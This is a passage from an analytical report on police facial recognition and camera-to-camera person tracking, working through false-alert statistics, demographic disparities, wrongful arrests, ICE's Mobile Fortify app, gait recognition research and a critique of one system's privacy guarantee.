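| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 |

The NPL's main results use a threshold of 55, which some forces have also used. Corsight's scale is different from NEC's, so 55 is not comparable with the Met's 0.64. At 55, the software missed about one known person in ten. Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 reduced false alerts from 48 to two, while the share of people recognised fell by only about seven percentage points. That is a good trade for the police, and helps explain how forces can report so few false alerts.

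Real watchlists would probably produce more misses than the test did. The laboratory used photographs taken in good lighting on the same day as the walks, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The testers also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the cameras, though many people in a real crowd would. However, some volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses, and the crowds and light were real. Recognition at threshold 55 ranged from 84 percent on one Oxford Street day to 93 percent at Piccadilly Circus, so conditions on the day noticeably affect the results.

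### Why longer watchlists cause more false alerts

Suppose a single comparison between a passer-by and the photograph of a stranger has a probability p of producing a false match. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p. With N photographs on the watchlist, the passer-by gets through without a false match only if all N comparisons come out right, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of people not on the list who set off an alert, is therefore:

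FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is small, this is close to N × p, so a watchlist ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts. The NPL used this rule to estimate the results for smaller watchlists from its test with 180,000 images. At threshold 55, that test implies a p of roughly one in 100 million. The average Met deployment scans about 15,500 faces, so a system with this p would perform as follows:

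| Watchlist size | FPIR | Expected false alerts among 15,500 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.0018% | 0.3 |
| 18,000 | 0.018% | 3 |
| 180,000 | 0.18% | 28 |
| 16.5 million | 15% | about 2,400 |

The last row gives the size of the Police National Database's collection of face records. Even with one error in 100 million comparisons, a live system that looked for everyone in that collection would be useless. The Met's results are much better than those in the second row, with one false alert in about 20 deployments, but it uses different software and sets its own threshold.

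A police force can offset the extra false alerts from a longer watchlist by raising the match threshold. In the Corsight test, each increase of 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts, so a list ten times as long would need a threshold about 12 points higher. Raising the threshold from 45 to 57 would reduce the share of sought people recognised from 94 to about 88 percent. Adding minor offenders to a watchlist therefore makes serious offenders slightly harder to find.

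The formula treats all comparisons as independent and equally likely to fail, which is not quite true because some people resemble many others, at least to the software. In the Corsight test, all seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three volunteers, and the group averages imply that one woman accounted for five of them in her ten walks. Even when the average is one error in thousands of walks, some people can get false alerts repeatedly.

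### Differences by sex and ethnicity

At threshold 55, Corsight's software recognised 94 percent of Black men on the watchlist, the highest rate of any group, and 86 percent of white men, the lowest. The NPL found that the differences were not statistically significant. False alerts differed much more between groups. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from the NPL's group averages, assuming about ten walks per volunteer.

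| Group | Volunteers | Recognised at threshold 55 | False alerts at threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 88% | 30 |
| Black men | 51 | 94% | 9 |
| Asian women | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Asian men | 45 | 92% | 3 |
| White women | 82 | 89% | 0 |
| White men | 86 | 86% | 2 |

Black women were 15 percent of the volunteers but had 30 of the 48 false alerts. The custody images contained equal numbers from all six groups, so the watchlist's make-up does not explain the disparity. At a lower threshold of 40, Black women had a false alert on 10.2 percent of walks and white women on 0.24 percent.

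The laboratory considered the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above because the differences were no longer statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts at 55, which the report acknowledges is too few to reveal a difference. All seven came from Black or Asian volunteers. Most likely, a higher threshold makes false alerts rare for everybody but still more common for some groups than others.

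The NPL's test of equity also allows unequal false alert rates if they are low enough. Police guidance suggests that fewer than one person in 1,000 should set off a false alert. With a threshold of 50 and 18,000 images, the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375, so the software fails. With 1,800 images, the rate is one in 3,700 and the software passes, though the ratio between the groups has not changed. The test is a reasonable standard for how much harm a deployment is likely to do, but a system can pass it even if most of its mistakes affect one group.

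The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many more products. The Metropolitan Police cites earlier NIST testing as evidence that it uses a high-performing algorithm. NIST mainly uses still photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, so its results are better evidence of how well software compares two clear faces than of how well it finds someone in a moving crowd. Its large 2019 study of demographic differences found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, with African and East Asian faces among the worst affected. NIST detected no such difference in a few of the search algorithms. The study is old, but it suggests that the Corsight pattern is common and that suppliers can avoid it.

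Essex Police, which has used Corsight's software, paused its use of live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In it, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes its recent audits.

### Eight of London's ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

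Ten is a small sample, but it is large enough for a simple check. Suppose the chance that any one false alert concerns a Black person is q. The binomial formula then gives the probability that at least eight out of ten would:

| Expected Black share of false alerts (q) | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.0004% |
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

The first row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census, and by that comparison the result is very unlikely to be chance. But the Met does not deploy its cameras evenly across London, and areas such as Croydon and Lewisham have larger Black populations. By the usual 5 percent standard, eight out of ten would be surprising unless q were at least about 49 percent.

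The make-up of the watchlist could also raise q, because false matches usually involve people who look alike. Suppose that false matches happen only within an ethnic group, that Black people are 40 percent of passers-by and 60 percent of the watchlist, and that everyone else counts as one group. False matches are then as likely among Black people (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24) as among everyone else (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), so q is 50 percent even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. These proportions are invented, and the real ones would have to be about that high across the whole year to make the result unremarkable.

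The force's reply is therefore too dismissive. Chance alone is a poor explanation unless Black people were already likely to make up about half of the false alerts. But no one can tell from the ten cases whether the cause is the software or the choice of places or people on the list. The Met cites NPL tests that found its software balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. Publishing the ethnic make-up of watchlists, with an estimate for the crowds, would let outsiders test the explanation properly.

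The number of people affected is small, but it will grow if the Met carries out its plans to scan many more faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

### From vans to fixed cameras

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met tried cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. Staff monitored the feeds remotely, but the cameras ran only when officers were present to respond. Over 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walked past and officers made 173 arrests. The Met's figure of one arrest every 35 minutes implies about 100 hours of operation, or a little over four hours per operation.

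| Deployment | Faces or passers-by | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 962 | 3,272 |
| Croydon fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| British Transport Police stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | none made |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | about 11,300 |

Croydon's results are slightly better than the Met's average, which is unsurprising because the force chose the area as a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well. The figures do not show that lamppost cameras recognise faces better than cameras on vans.

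The railway trial did far worse at finding people. It began at London Bridge in February 2026 with NEC's NeoFace M40 software, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the trial cost £320,000 and that no arrests resulted directly from facial recognition. At the Met's rate of one correct alert per 1,523 faces, the first 330,000 faces should have produced more than 200 correct alerts. Chance is not a plausible explanation for why they produced none.

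The watchlist may have been too narrow, since the force said it was looking for people wanted for serious offences. But Cambridgeshire Police got matches in Peterborough with fewer than 600 people on each list. They scanned 56,534 faces in two operations, and nine of the ten alerts were confirmed matches, according to McMillan. A local list may work better in a town centre than in a station full of commuters from across the country. People on the watchlist may also have avoided the stations, because the force published the dates and locations beforehand, or the software may have missed them. The force could at least measure how often the software misses people at the stations by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk through, as in the 2022 test.

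British Transport Police extended the trial anyway, as it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. The first Underground deployment was at Victoria in August 2026.

Police first used live facial recognition in Norwich on 21 November 2026, and an inspector told Greatest Hits Radio that the deployment had generated "a great deal of positive engagement" (*Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation*). The cameras scanned over 7,000 people and found no matches, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), which cites the Norwich Evening News. At the Met's average rate, a crowd that size would have produced four or five correct alerts, so one day without a match is weak evidence about either the software or the city. The Home Office's three days at the port of Holyhead in November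 2025 are similarly weak evidence. Cameras there scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 and raised no alerts, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*.

The Met announced in June 2026 that it would put up dozens of remotely monitored fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). It planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026). Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, expects the central London cameras to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 300,000 a day, they would exceed the number the Met scanned in 2024–25 in under two weeks. If the false alert rate stayed the same, the system would wrongly flag about one person a day.

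### Council cameras

Some councils have gone further towards continuous scanning than the police. North Tyneside has facial recognition switched on in 193 cameras and Preston in 130, according to figures Liberty Investigates obtained through freedom-of-information requests for *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026).

North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 of its cameras, many of them in housing blocks, and adds people to them at the request of Northumbria Police. The council's purposes include finding vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". Preston, by contrast, said that it used a watchlist on only one indoor camera, at a council help centre, to recognise people banned from the town hall. Without a watchlist, Preston's other 129 cameras cannot alert anyone to a sought person, so they are not doing live facial recognition in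 the usual sense. Police can view Preston's live feeds during an investigation.

It is unclear how many other councils use the technology. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told Comparitech that they did, but later told Liberty Investigates that they did not. Part of the confusion may be because many new cameras have facial recognition built in, and some councils have never switched it on.

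A permanent network also needs a lower error rate than a van that works for a few hours. If each of North Tyneside's cameras saw 2,000 faces a day, the network would scan 386,000 faces daily. It would produce about one false alert a day at the Met's rate, and 68 at the rate the NPL expected from Corsight's software with a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 images. The council's actual rate will depend on its software, threshold and watchlist. Officers would not always be nearby to check the alerts.

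## Searching face databases from a photograph

In a retrospective face search, which needs no watchlist, police start with a picture of someone unknown, such as a thief on a shop's video, and search a stored database of faces to identify them. *Police use of facial recognition*, a British government guide, describes the usual process. An investigator sends the picture to a trained operator, who compares it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software lists the most similar photographs, and the operator decides whether any of them shows the same person. An investigating officer then makes further checks.

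Unlike live face recognition, many searches from a photograph use a low match threshold or none, so the operator gets a list of candidates even if the right person is not in the database.

### Why the top candidate can look right

Suppose that photographs of strangers score 0.10 on average against the picture from the crime, known as the probe image. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best score among strangers rises with the size of the database:

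| Photographs of strangers | Typical best score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 1 million | 0.49 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.59 |

If a sharp picture of the thief scores 0.80 against his own custody photograph, he comes first in all three databases. If a dark, blurred still lowers that score to 0.50, he barely beats the highest-scoring stranger among a million, and about 340 strangers outscore him among 1.2 billion. If he isn't in the database at all, a stranger always comes first. The software has rated that stranger as looking more like the thief than anyone else in the database, so an operator or a witness may well mistake him for the thief too.

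Police have sometimes made searches less reliable by replacing or editing poor images. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law, describes a New York case in which a still of a man stealing beer was too pixelated to produce useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested a man from the resulting list. Garvie also found that officers had pasted other people's open eyes or closed lips onto probe images. These edits give the software a clearer face but add features that aren't the suspect's.

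### How well people check the candidates

Police forces usually point to human review as the safeguard. White, Dunn and colleagues tested human review in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using the system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants saw one photograph and the software's most similar candidates from a large passport database, then decided whether the same person was among them. Students were wrong in more than half of the decisions about adults and over 60 percent of those about children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, so ordinary practice on the job didn't seem to help. Specialist facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points. The test used passport photographs, which are much clearer than most crime footage.

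The software's choice can also influence the reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked several hundred volunteers to rate whether two photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision by a computer or another person. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the response scale, whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person. The volunteers were no better or worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "same person" label made them more willing to accept a match. A second reviewer is therefore a weaker check if they know what the first one decided.

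### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. The following March, a Michigan State Police examiner used a still from the dim security video to search a database of about 49 million photographs, including driver's license pictures. An old license photograph of Robert Williams came ninth on the list of possible matches, and the examiner selected it. The report sent to Detroit police included a warning that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

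Detectives then showed a security contractor for the shop a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. She had seen the theft only on video, and she chose Williams. Her choice added very little evidence, because she was comparing the same poor footage with a face that the software and the examiner had already selected for resembling the one in it.

Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. He was released on bond, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based only on a face search, or based only on a face search followed directly by a line-up.

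In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed police face searches. Three cases reported since then bring the total to at least 11. Police arrested Robert Dillon in Florida and Trevis Williams in New York, although Williams was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota. The true number is probably higher, since defendants often don't learn that police used a face search. Nobody knows how many face searches American police run, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

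Briefly's *Met police to pilot facial recognition identity checks, mayor confirms* describes a similar case in Britain, which the Guardian reported in February 2026. Police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away, which he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The National Physical Laboratory had already found that, at one setting, the Police National Database's search software returned false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

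### Mobile Fortify

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) run face searches on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The agent points the camera at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with government databases. It can return the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which is based on the app's user manuals. Agents can also photograph fingers to search for matching fingerprints. They can scan identity documents too, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), which cites the government's inventory of its AI systems.

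The images include photographs that border officers take of travelers, so people can be in the databases without having been arrested. The manuals give a total of 200 million images, but Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found more than 1.2 billion face images in records from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. The two figures may not conflict, because a single search doesn't necessarily cover all the department's images.

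At the rate of one false match per 100 million comparisons implied by the Corsight test, each scan would produce about two false matches among 200 million images and 12 among 1.2 billion. Mobile Fortify uses different software, from NEC, and a higher threshold would reduce those numbers. According to Facia, a face recognition vendor, DHS says that its matching standards are highly reliable and that the app does not scrape social media. That reliability claim is hard to assess without the threshold and both error rates.

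According to court testimony, agents in Oregon scanned a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different names. 404 Media reported that both were wrong. An agent testified that he "didn't know" which was correct, according to The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent*. The agents still cited the "possible match" as grounds for detaining her, along with the fact that she spoke Spanish and the people she was with.

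The case is hard to reconcile with how ICE reportedly treats the results. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* includes a statement from Democratic congressman Bennie Thompson that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship if the app indicated otherwise. If that is the practice, an officer could trust a false match over the document that would show it was wrong.

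Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026, partly over agents' use of Mobile Fortify on the street. They say in their complaint that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If use began when DHS approved the app in May 2025, that is about 400 scans a day. Minnesota also sued, but over the whole federal enforcement campaign in the state. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used Mobile Fortify throughout that campaign. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, though it is unclear how many depended on a face match.

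According to a DHS privacy document cited by the privacy group EPIC (2025), people cannot opt out of a scan, and the government keeps the picture for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police already had access by June, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

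ICE can also search faces from the web. It signed a contract with Clearview AI in September 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Clearview built its database by copying photographs from websites and social media, so a person can be in it because a friend posted a picture. The company says it has more than 50 billion images. Its database is more likely than a collection of custody photographs to include the right person, but it also contains far more lookalikes.

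### Handheld checks in London

British police call street checks of this kind operator-initiated facial recognition. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* explains that an officer who has stopped someone and is unsure who they are can photograph them and search for a match without arresting them. Police in South Wales and Gwent were already using it when London's mayor confirmed the Metropolitan Police's plans in February 2026. The force announced in November that 100 officers were trying it on the streets, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). According to a summary by Crow's Nest, the Independent reported that the trial would last six months and that officers could search about a million custody images without the person's consent.

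The London app also uses NEC software, but its database is far smaller than ICE's. At the same rate of one error per 100 million comparisons, searching a million images would produce a false match for one person in 100, while a search of ICE's database would produce several for every person. The police promised to delete the biometric data "straight away" if there was no match, according to Hackney Citizen's *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*. A Londoner who has never been in custody should therefore leave no biometric record, whereas ICE would keep their photograph for 15 years.

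The mayor defends the trial by arguing that officers would otherwise have to arrest people to identify them. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch objects that people don't generally have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different stops. The app spares someone a trip to the police station if officers would otherwise have arrested them, but adds an identity check if officers would have let them go. The trial will be much more informative if the force records how many stops are of each kind.

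Big Brother Watch found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the scans in South Wales but 7 percent of the population, which means officers scanned them roughly four times as often as everyone else, relative to population. These figures measure whom officers chose to scan, not how often the software was wrong. Population is also only a rough comparison, because the people police stop are not a random sample of residents. Still, a gap that large needs explaining before more forces adopt the app. Wilding and Dathan (2026) found in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* that several forces were already quietly adopting it.

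### Street checks and riot footage in France

French police search TAJ, a criminal records database with nine million frontal portraits, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. Official inspectors reported in 2023 that officers frequently used the database during identity checks on the street. One written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, gives a rise in face searches from 375,000 in 2019 to one million in 2024, but another gives nearly 2.5 million for 2024. A third describes a video, filmed in Paris in May 2026, that reportedly shows an officer photographing someone and comparing the face with TAJ. The minister had said in April that this practice was forbidden.

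After riots and looting in October 2026, the justice minister announced that police would use facial recognition to compare mugshots with images from social media. The search of street footage was a separate operation, and officers did much of it by eye, according to *How are French police identifying looters* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times. A dozen specialists in Paris had access to 80,000 cameras. They often started with a clip on TikTok or Instagram, worked out the location, and looked for the same crime in the camera footage. One officer followed four youths he was convinced were looters from camera to camera as they carried their haul almost to their homes, without needing to know their names.

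## Following people between cameras without their faces

The Paris officer who followed four youths from camera to camera did by eye what re-identification software tries to do automatically. The software relies mostly on clothing, and partly on build, hair and bags, so it works best over minutes or hours, before people change clothes.

### Handing a person over to the next camera

A detector finds each person, and the software crops the picture to that person. Bad crops cause errors later. Jia, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *EPAN*, worked with low-mounted cameras in industrial equipment rooms, where crops often included cabinets and pipes or cut off a worker's legs. A network can then mistake a cabinet's texture for clothing. Their system estimates how to shift and rescale each crop before recognising the person.

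A neural network trained on pictures of the same people taken by several cameras turns the crop into an embedding. As in face recognition, the software compares this embedding with stored ones and ranks the candidates. Here, the stored embeddings are of people seen on nearby cameras.

Travel times rule out many candidates. If two cameras are 400 metres apart, walking between them at a normal speed of 1.4 metres a second takes nearly five minutes. Anyone who reached the second camera after one minute would have had to run at 24 kilometres an hour. If the software accepts arrivals between three and ten minutes, and 600 people an hour pass the second camera, it has to check only about 70 of them. Having fewer candidates means fewer lookalikes, just as a short watchlist causes fewer false alerts. But the time window also excludes someone who stops for coffee or catches a bus.

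The network can also use the camera layout directly. *CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives more weight to links between cameras that are close together. On a standard test, its top match was correct in 97.5 percent of searches with the layout and 95.2 percent without it. Position errors of about five metres reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a rough map seems to be enough.

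### Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also measures how high the person's other pictures rank.

Suppose a collection holds three pictures of a woman, and a search for her ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th. Precision at each of those ranks is the share of results up to that point that show her: 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72. A search for a man ranks his two pictures 2nd and 4th, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. Rank-1 accuracy is 50 percent, because only one of the two searches has a correct top result. Mean average precision (mAP) is (0.72 + 0.50) / 2, or 61 percent. Someone reconstructing a route needs all the sightings, so mAP is often the more relevant figure.

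### How errors add up along a route

If each handover is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n handovers are right with probability pⁿ.

| Each handover right | 5 handovers | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If the software is right in 95 percent of handovers between cameras, about four in ten routes will contain a mistake after ten handovers. After a wrong handover, the software may follow a stranger accurately, and the map then shows two people's movements as one continuous route.

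Real errors are not independent, because some people are harder to follow than others. Suppose half the people wear distinctive clothes and the system matches them correctly at 99 percent of handovers, while the rest wear dark coats and it matches them at 91 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but the system follows 90 percent of the first group through ten handovers and only 39 percent of the second.

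A later face match can correct some of this. If a clear view after five handovers matches a face from the start of the route, the software has the right person again, and the chance of following them correctly through the next five is 77 percent. A failed match would be a reason to go back and check the earlier sightings. A successful match doesn't prove that every sighting in between was right, since the software could have followed a stranger for a while and then picked up the original person again. Using this check also means that the tracking relies partly on face recognition.

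People can also correct the links. If a reviewer corrects four in five wrong handovers, accuracy per handover rises from 95 to 99 percent, and the chance of getting all ten handovers on a route right rises from 60 to 90 percent. Reviewers may correct fewer than that, because people readily accept software's suggestions when they compare faces.

### Good scores on familiar cameras

| Dataset | People in dataset | System | Rank-1 | mAP |
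|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | CityGuard | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| MARS (video) | 1,261 | CityGuard | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| MSMT17 | 4,101 | CityGuard | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| MSMT17, after training only on Market-1501 | 4,101 | CityGuard | 66.8% | 54.1% |
| Inspection-Personnel | 1,000 | EPAN | 90.1% | 78.8% |

Researchers train a system on some of the people in each dataset and test it on the rest. Market-1501, which was recorded by six cameras outside a campus supermarket, is now nearly solved. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, a 2021 system's top match was the right person in 95.2 percent of searches (its rank-1 accuracy).

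The two MSMT17 rows are more useful for anyone buying such a system. When CityGuard had trained only on Market-1501, its accuracy on MSMT17 was 28 points lower. This gap is approximate because the higher score comes from a sample of 1,000 test images. A network learns the lighting, angles and backgrounds of its training cameras, which all change at a new site. Both datasets come from university campuses, so moving to a city with different weather and clothes could well reduce accuracy even more.

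Uniforms also make people harder to tell apart. Jia and colleagues collected over 50,000 pictures of 1,000 inspection workers, many in similar overalls and helmets. Existing systems that they tested on these pictures without retraining scored below 80 percent in rank-1 accuracy and below 60 percent in mean average precision. Their own system did better, but they had trained it on pictures from the same workplace.

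A change of clothes removes the main clue for recognizing someone without seeing their face. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested their FarSight system on 109 people who wore different outfits in the stored pictures and the search videos. Using body shape alone, FarSight ranked the right person in its top five matches 81 percent of the time, from a collection that also included 111 other people. But when the researchers set the match threshold so that 1 percent of people outside the collection were falsely matched, it missed 74 percent of the people it should have found.

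The gap between 81 percent found and 74 percent missed shows how much a benchmark can overstate a system's performance when the right person is always in the collection, as in the tests of searches by description. However, a benchmark search usually covers the whole collection without a travel-time window, so 66.8 percent does not directly estimate how often a handover would succeed.

Tracking with many cameras at once needs a score for whole routes. Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics*, list IDF1 among the usual measures. It compares the frames in which the system gives a person the right identity with those in which it gives a wrong one or none:

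IDF1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong identity + missed identity)

If a man appears in 1,000 frames and the system switches him to a new identity after 700, those 700 frames are correct and the other 300 each count as two errors, one for the wrong identity and one for the missing correct identity. IDF1 is 1,400 / 2,000, or 70 percent, even though the system detected him in every frame. Where camera views overlap, the software can place each person's feet on a shared floor plan and join detections at the same spot, which helps when two people look alike. Across gaps between cameras, it has to rely on appearance and travel time.

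### Gait, body shape and the BRIAR programme

Gait recognition uses a network to turn a sequence of pictures of someone walking into an embedding that reflects their stride, posture and arm movement. It then compares this embedding with those of stored walks. Body-shape recognition is meant to capture a person's build even when they change clothes. The two overlap in practice, because a gait network given images of the whole body can also use its shape.

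The US programme BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range) combines both with faces. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began it in November 2021 as a 48-month effort. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) gives the aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers and drones. The intended uses include counterterrorism, border security and protecting military forces. Xiaoming Liu, one of FarSight's developers, says in his talk *Biometric Recognition* that seven full teams and two partial ones took part in the first phase, and two remained in the third.

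FarSight's main test used 424 people, filmed from far away or from above. Each search covered a database of about 880 people.

| Evidence used | Face visible: right person in top 20 | Face visible: missed at 1% false positives | Face unusable: right person in top 20 | Face unusable: missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
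| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 95.5% | 44.9% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

Gait worked very well for making shortlists. If an analyst already knew that a person was in the database, a list of 20 candidates would include them nine times in ten, even with no usable face. But when the system had to apply a threshold that allowed a false positive rate of 1 percent, the full system missed more than two thirds of people whose faces it couldn't use. That rate is also far too high for a busy street. In an average Metropolitan Police deployment of 15,500 faces, it would produce 155 false alerts. A stricter threshold would miss even more people.

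NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) found that face recognition was possible at 300 metres even in turbulent air, but much less accurate from 650 metres. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32 percent of people in a NIST test on BRIAR footage, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 percent. FarSight's clear lead is weak evidence for gait or body recognition, because both were outside the scope of NIST's evaluation. NIST also counts a person as found if the software recognises them in any fragment of a broken track, so the test doesn't measure whether the software can follow someone continuously.

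*TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) presents a better way to combine frames from a long video. The method measures how similar each training picture's embedding is to the average embedding for the right person and to the average for the closest wrong person. A second network learns to predict both similarities from the picture alone. The system then discards frames that it predicts will look more like someone else and gives the best remaining frames more weight.

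With a face network trained on ordinary web photographs, this method raised the share of true matches accepted on BRIAR footage from 8.5 to 59.8 percent, at a threshold allowing one false match per million comparisons. A network trained on BRIAR footage reached 75 percent with plain averaging, so training on similar conditions helped more than the improved method did. Body embeddings were harder to use because similarities to the right person and to the closest wrong one both clustered around 0.97. Tu and colleagues had to stretch the similarity scale before the weights made any difference. They report that the adjusted method improved combined face and body identification on two camera networks it had not been trained on.

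*GaitFace* (2026) notes that access to the BRIAR data is highly restricted, so few outsiders can check the results. But FarSight's developers retrained and tested a version on a smaller public part of the data, which produced the changed-clothes result.

Storage is no obstacle to wider use. FarSight's face, gait and body embeddings take up 0.041 megabytes per person, so a million people would fit in 41 gigabytes. Processing is a bigger problem, because the full system handled about seven frames of high-definition video a second, slower than most cameras record.

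### What police are known to use

The best-documented example in the United States is Track, a tool from the company Veritone that follows people by build, hair, clothing and accessories. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 that Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had begun using it in criminal investigations in 2024. The customer count doesn't measure how often Track follows the wrong person. Searches of Flock's video for people by their clothes are also well documented, though finding everyone who fits a description requires less precision than linking sightings of one person.

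The evidence for gait recognition relies more on vendor claims. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using gait recognition software from the Chinese company Watrix. The company said the software worked from 50 metres away and was 94 percent accurate. BRIAR's later results give good reason to doubt that it would be as accurate with strangers in a crowd.

The inspection workers in the EPAN study were real employees, filmed over six months, and the researchers suggest attendance monitoring as one use. The study documents that the pictures were collected, but it doesn't document a working tracking system. BRIAR's published results also come from research trials, with volunteers.

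### Testing CityGuard's privacy guarantee

CityGuard's designers say that it protects privacy by adding random noise to the stored embeddings. The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from what a system releases. The number ε measures the strength of this guarantee. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

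Fu and colleagues report that CityGuard's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 falls only from 97.5 to 90.8 percent at ε = 2. Their own formula for the noise makes this hard to believe:

σ ≥ S × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in each number of the embedding, and S is the furthest an embedding can move when one person's data changes. If embeddings have a length of at most 1, S can be as large as 2. With that S, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 2, σ is about 4.8. Without noise, the similarity between two pictures lies between −1 and 1. Noise of 4.8 would hide any difference between the right person and a stranger, so the right picture would rarely rank first among thousands of stored pictures. The reported accuracy almost certainly comes from much less noise, which means the privacy guarantee is much weaker.

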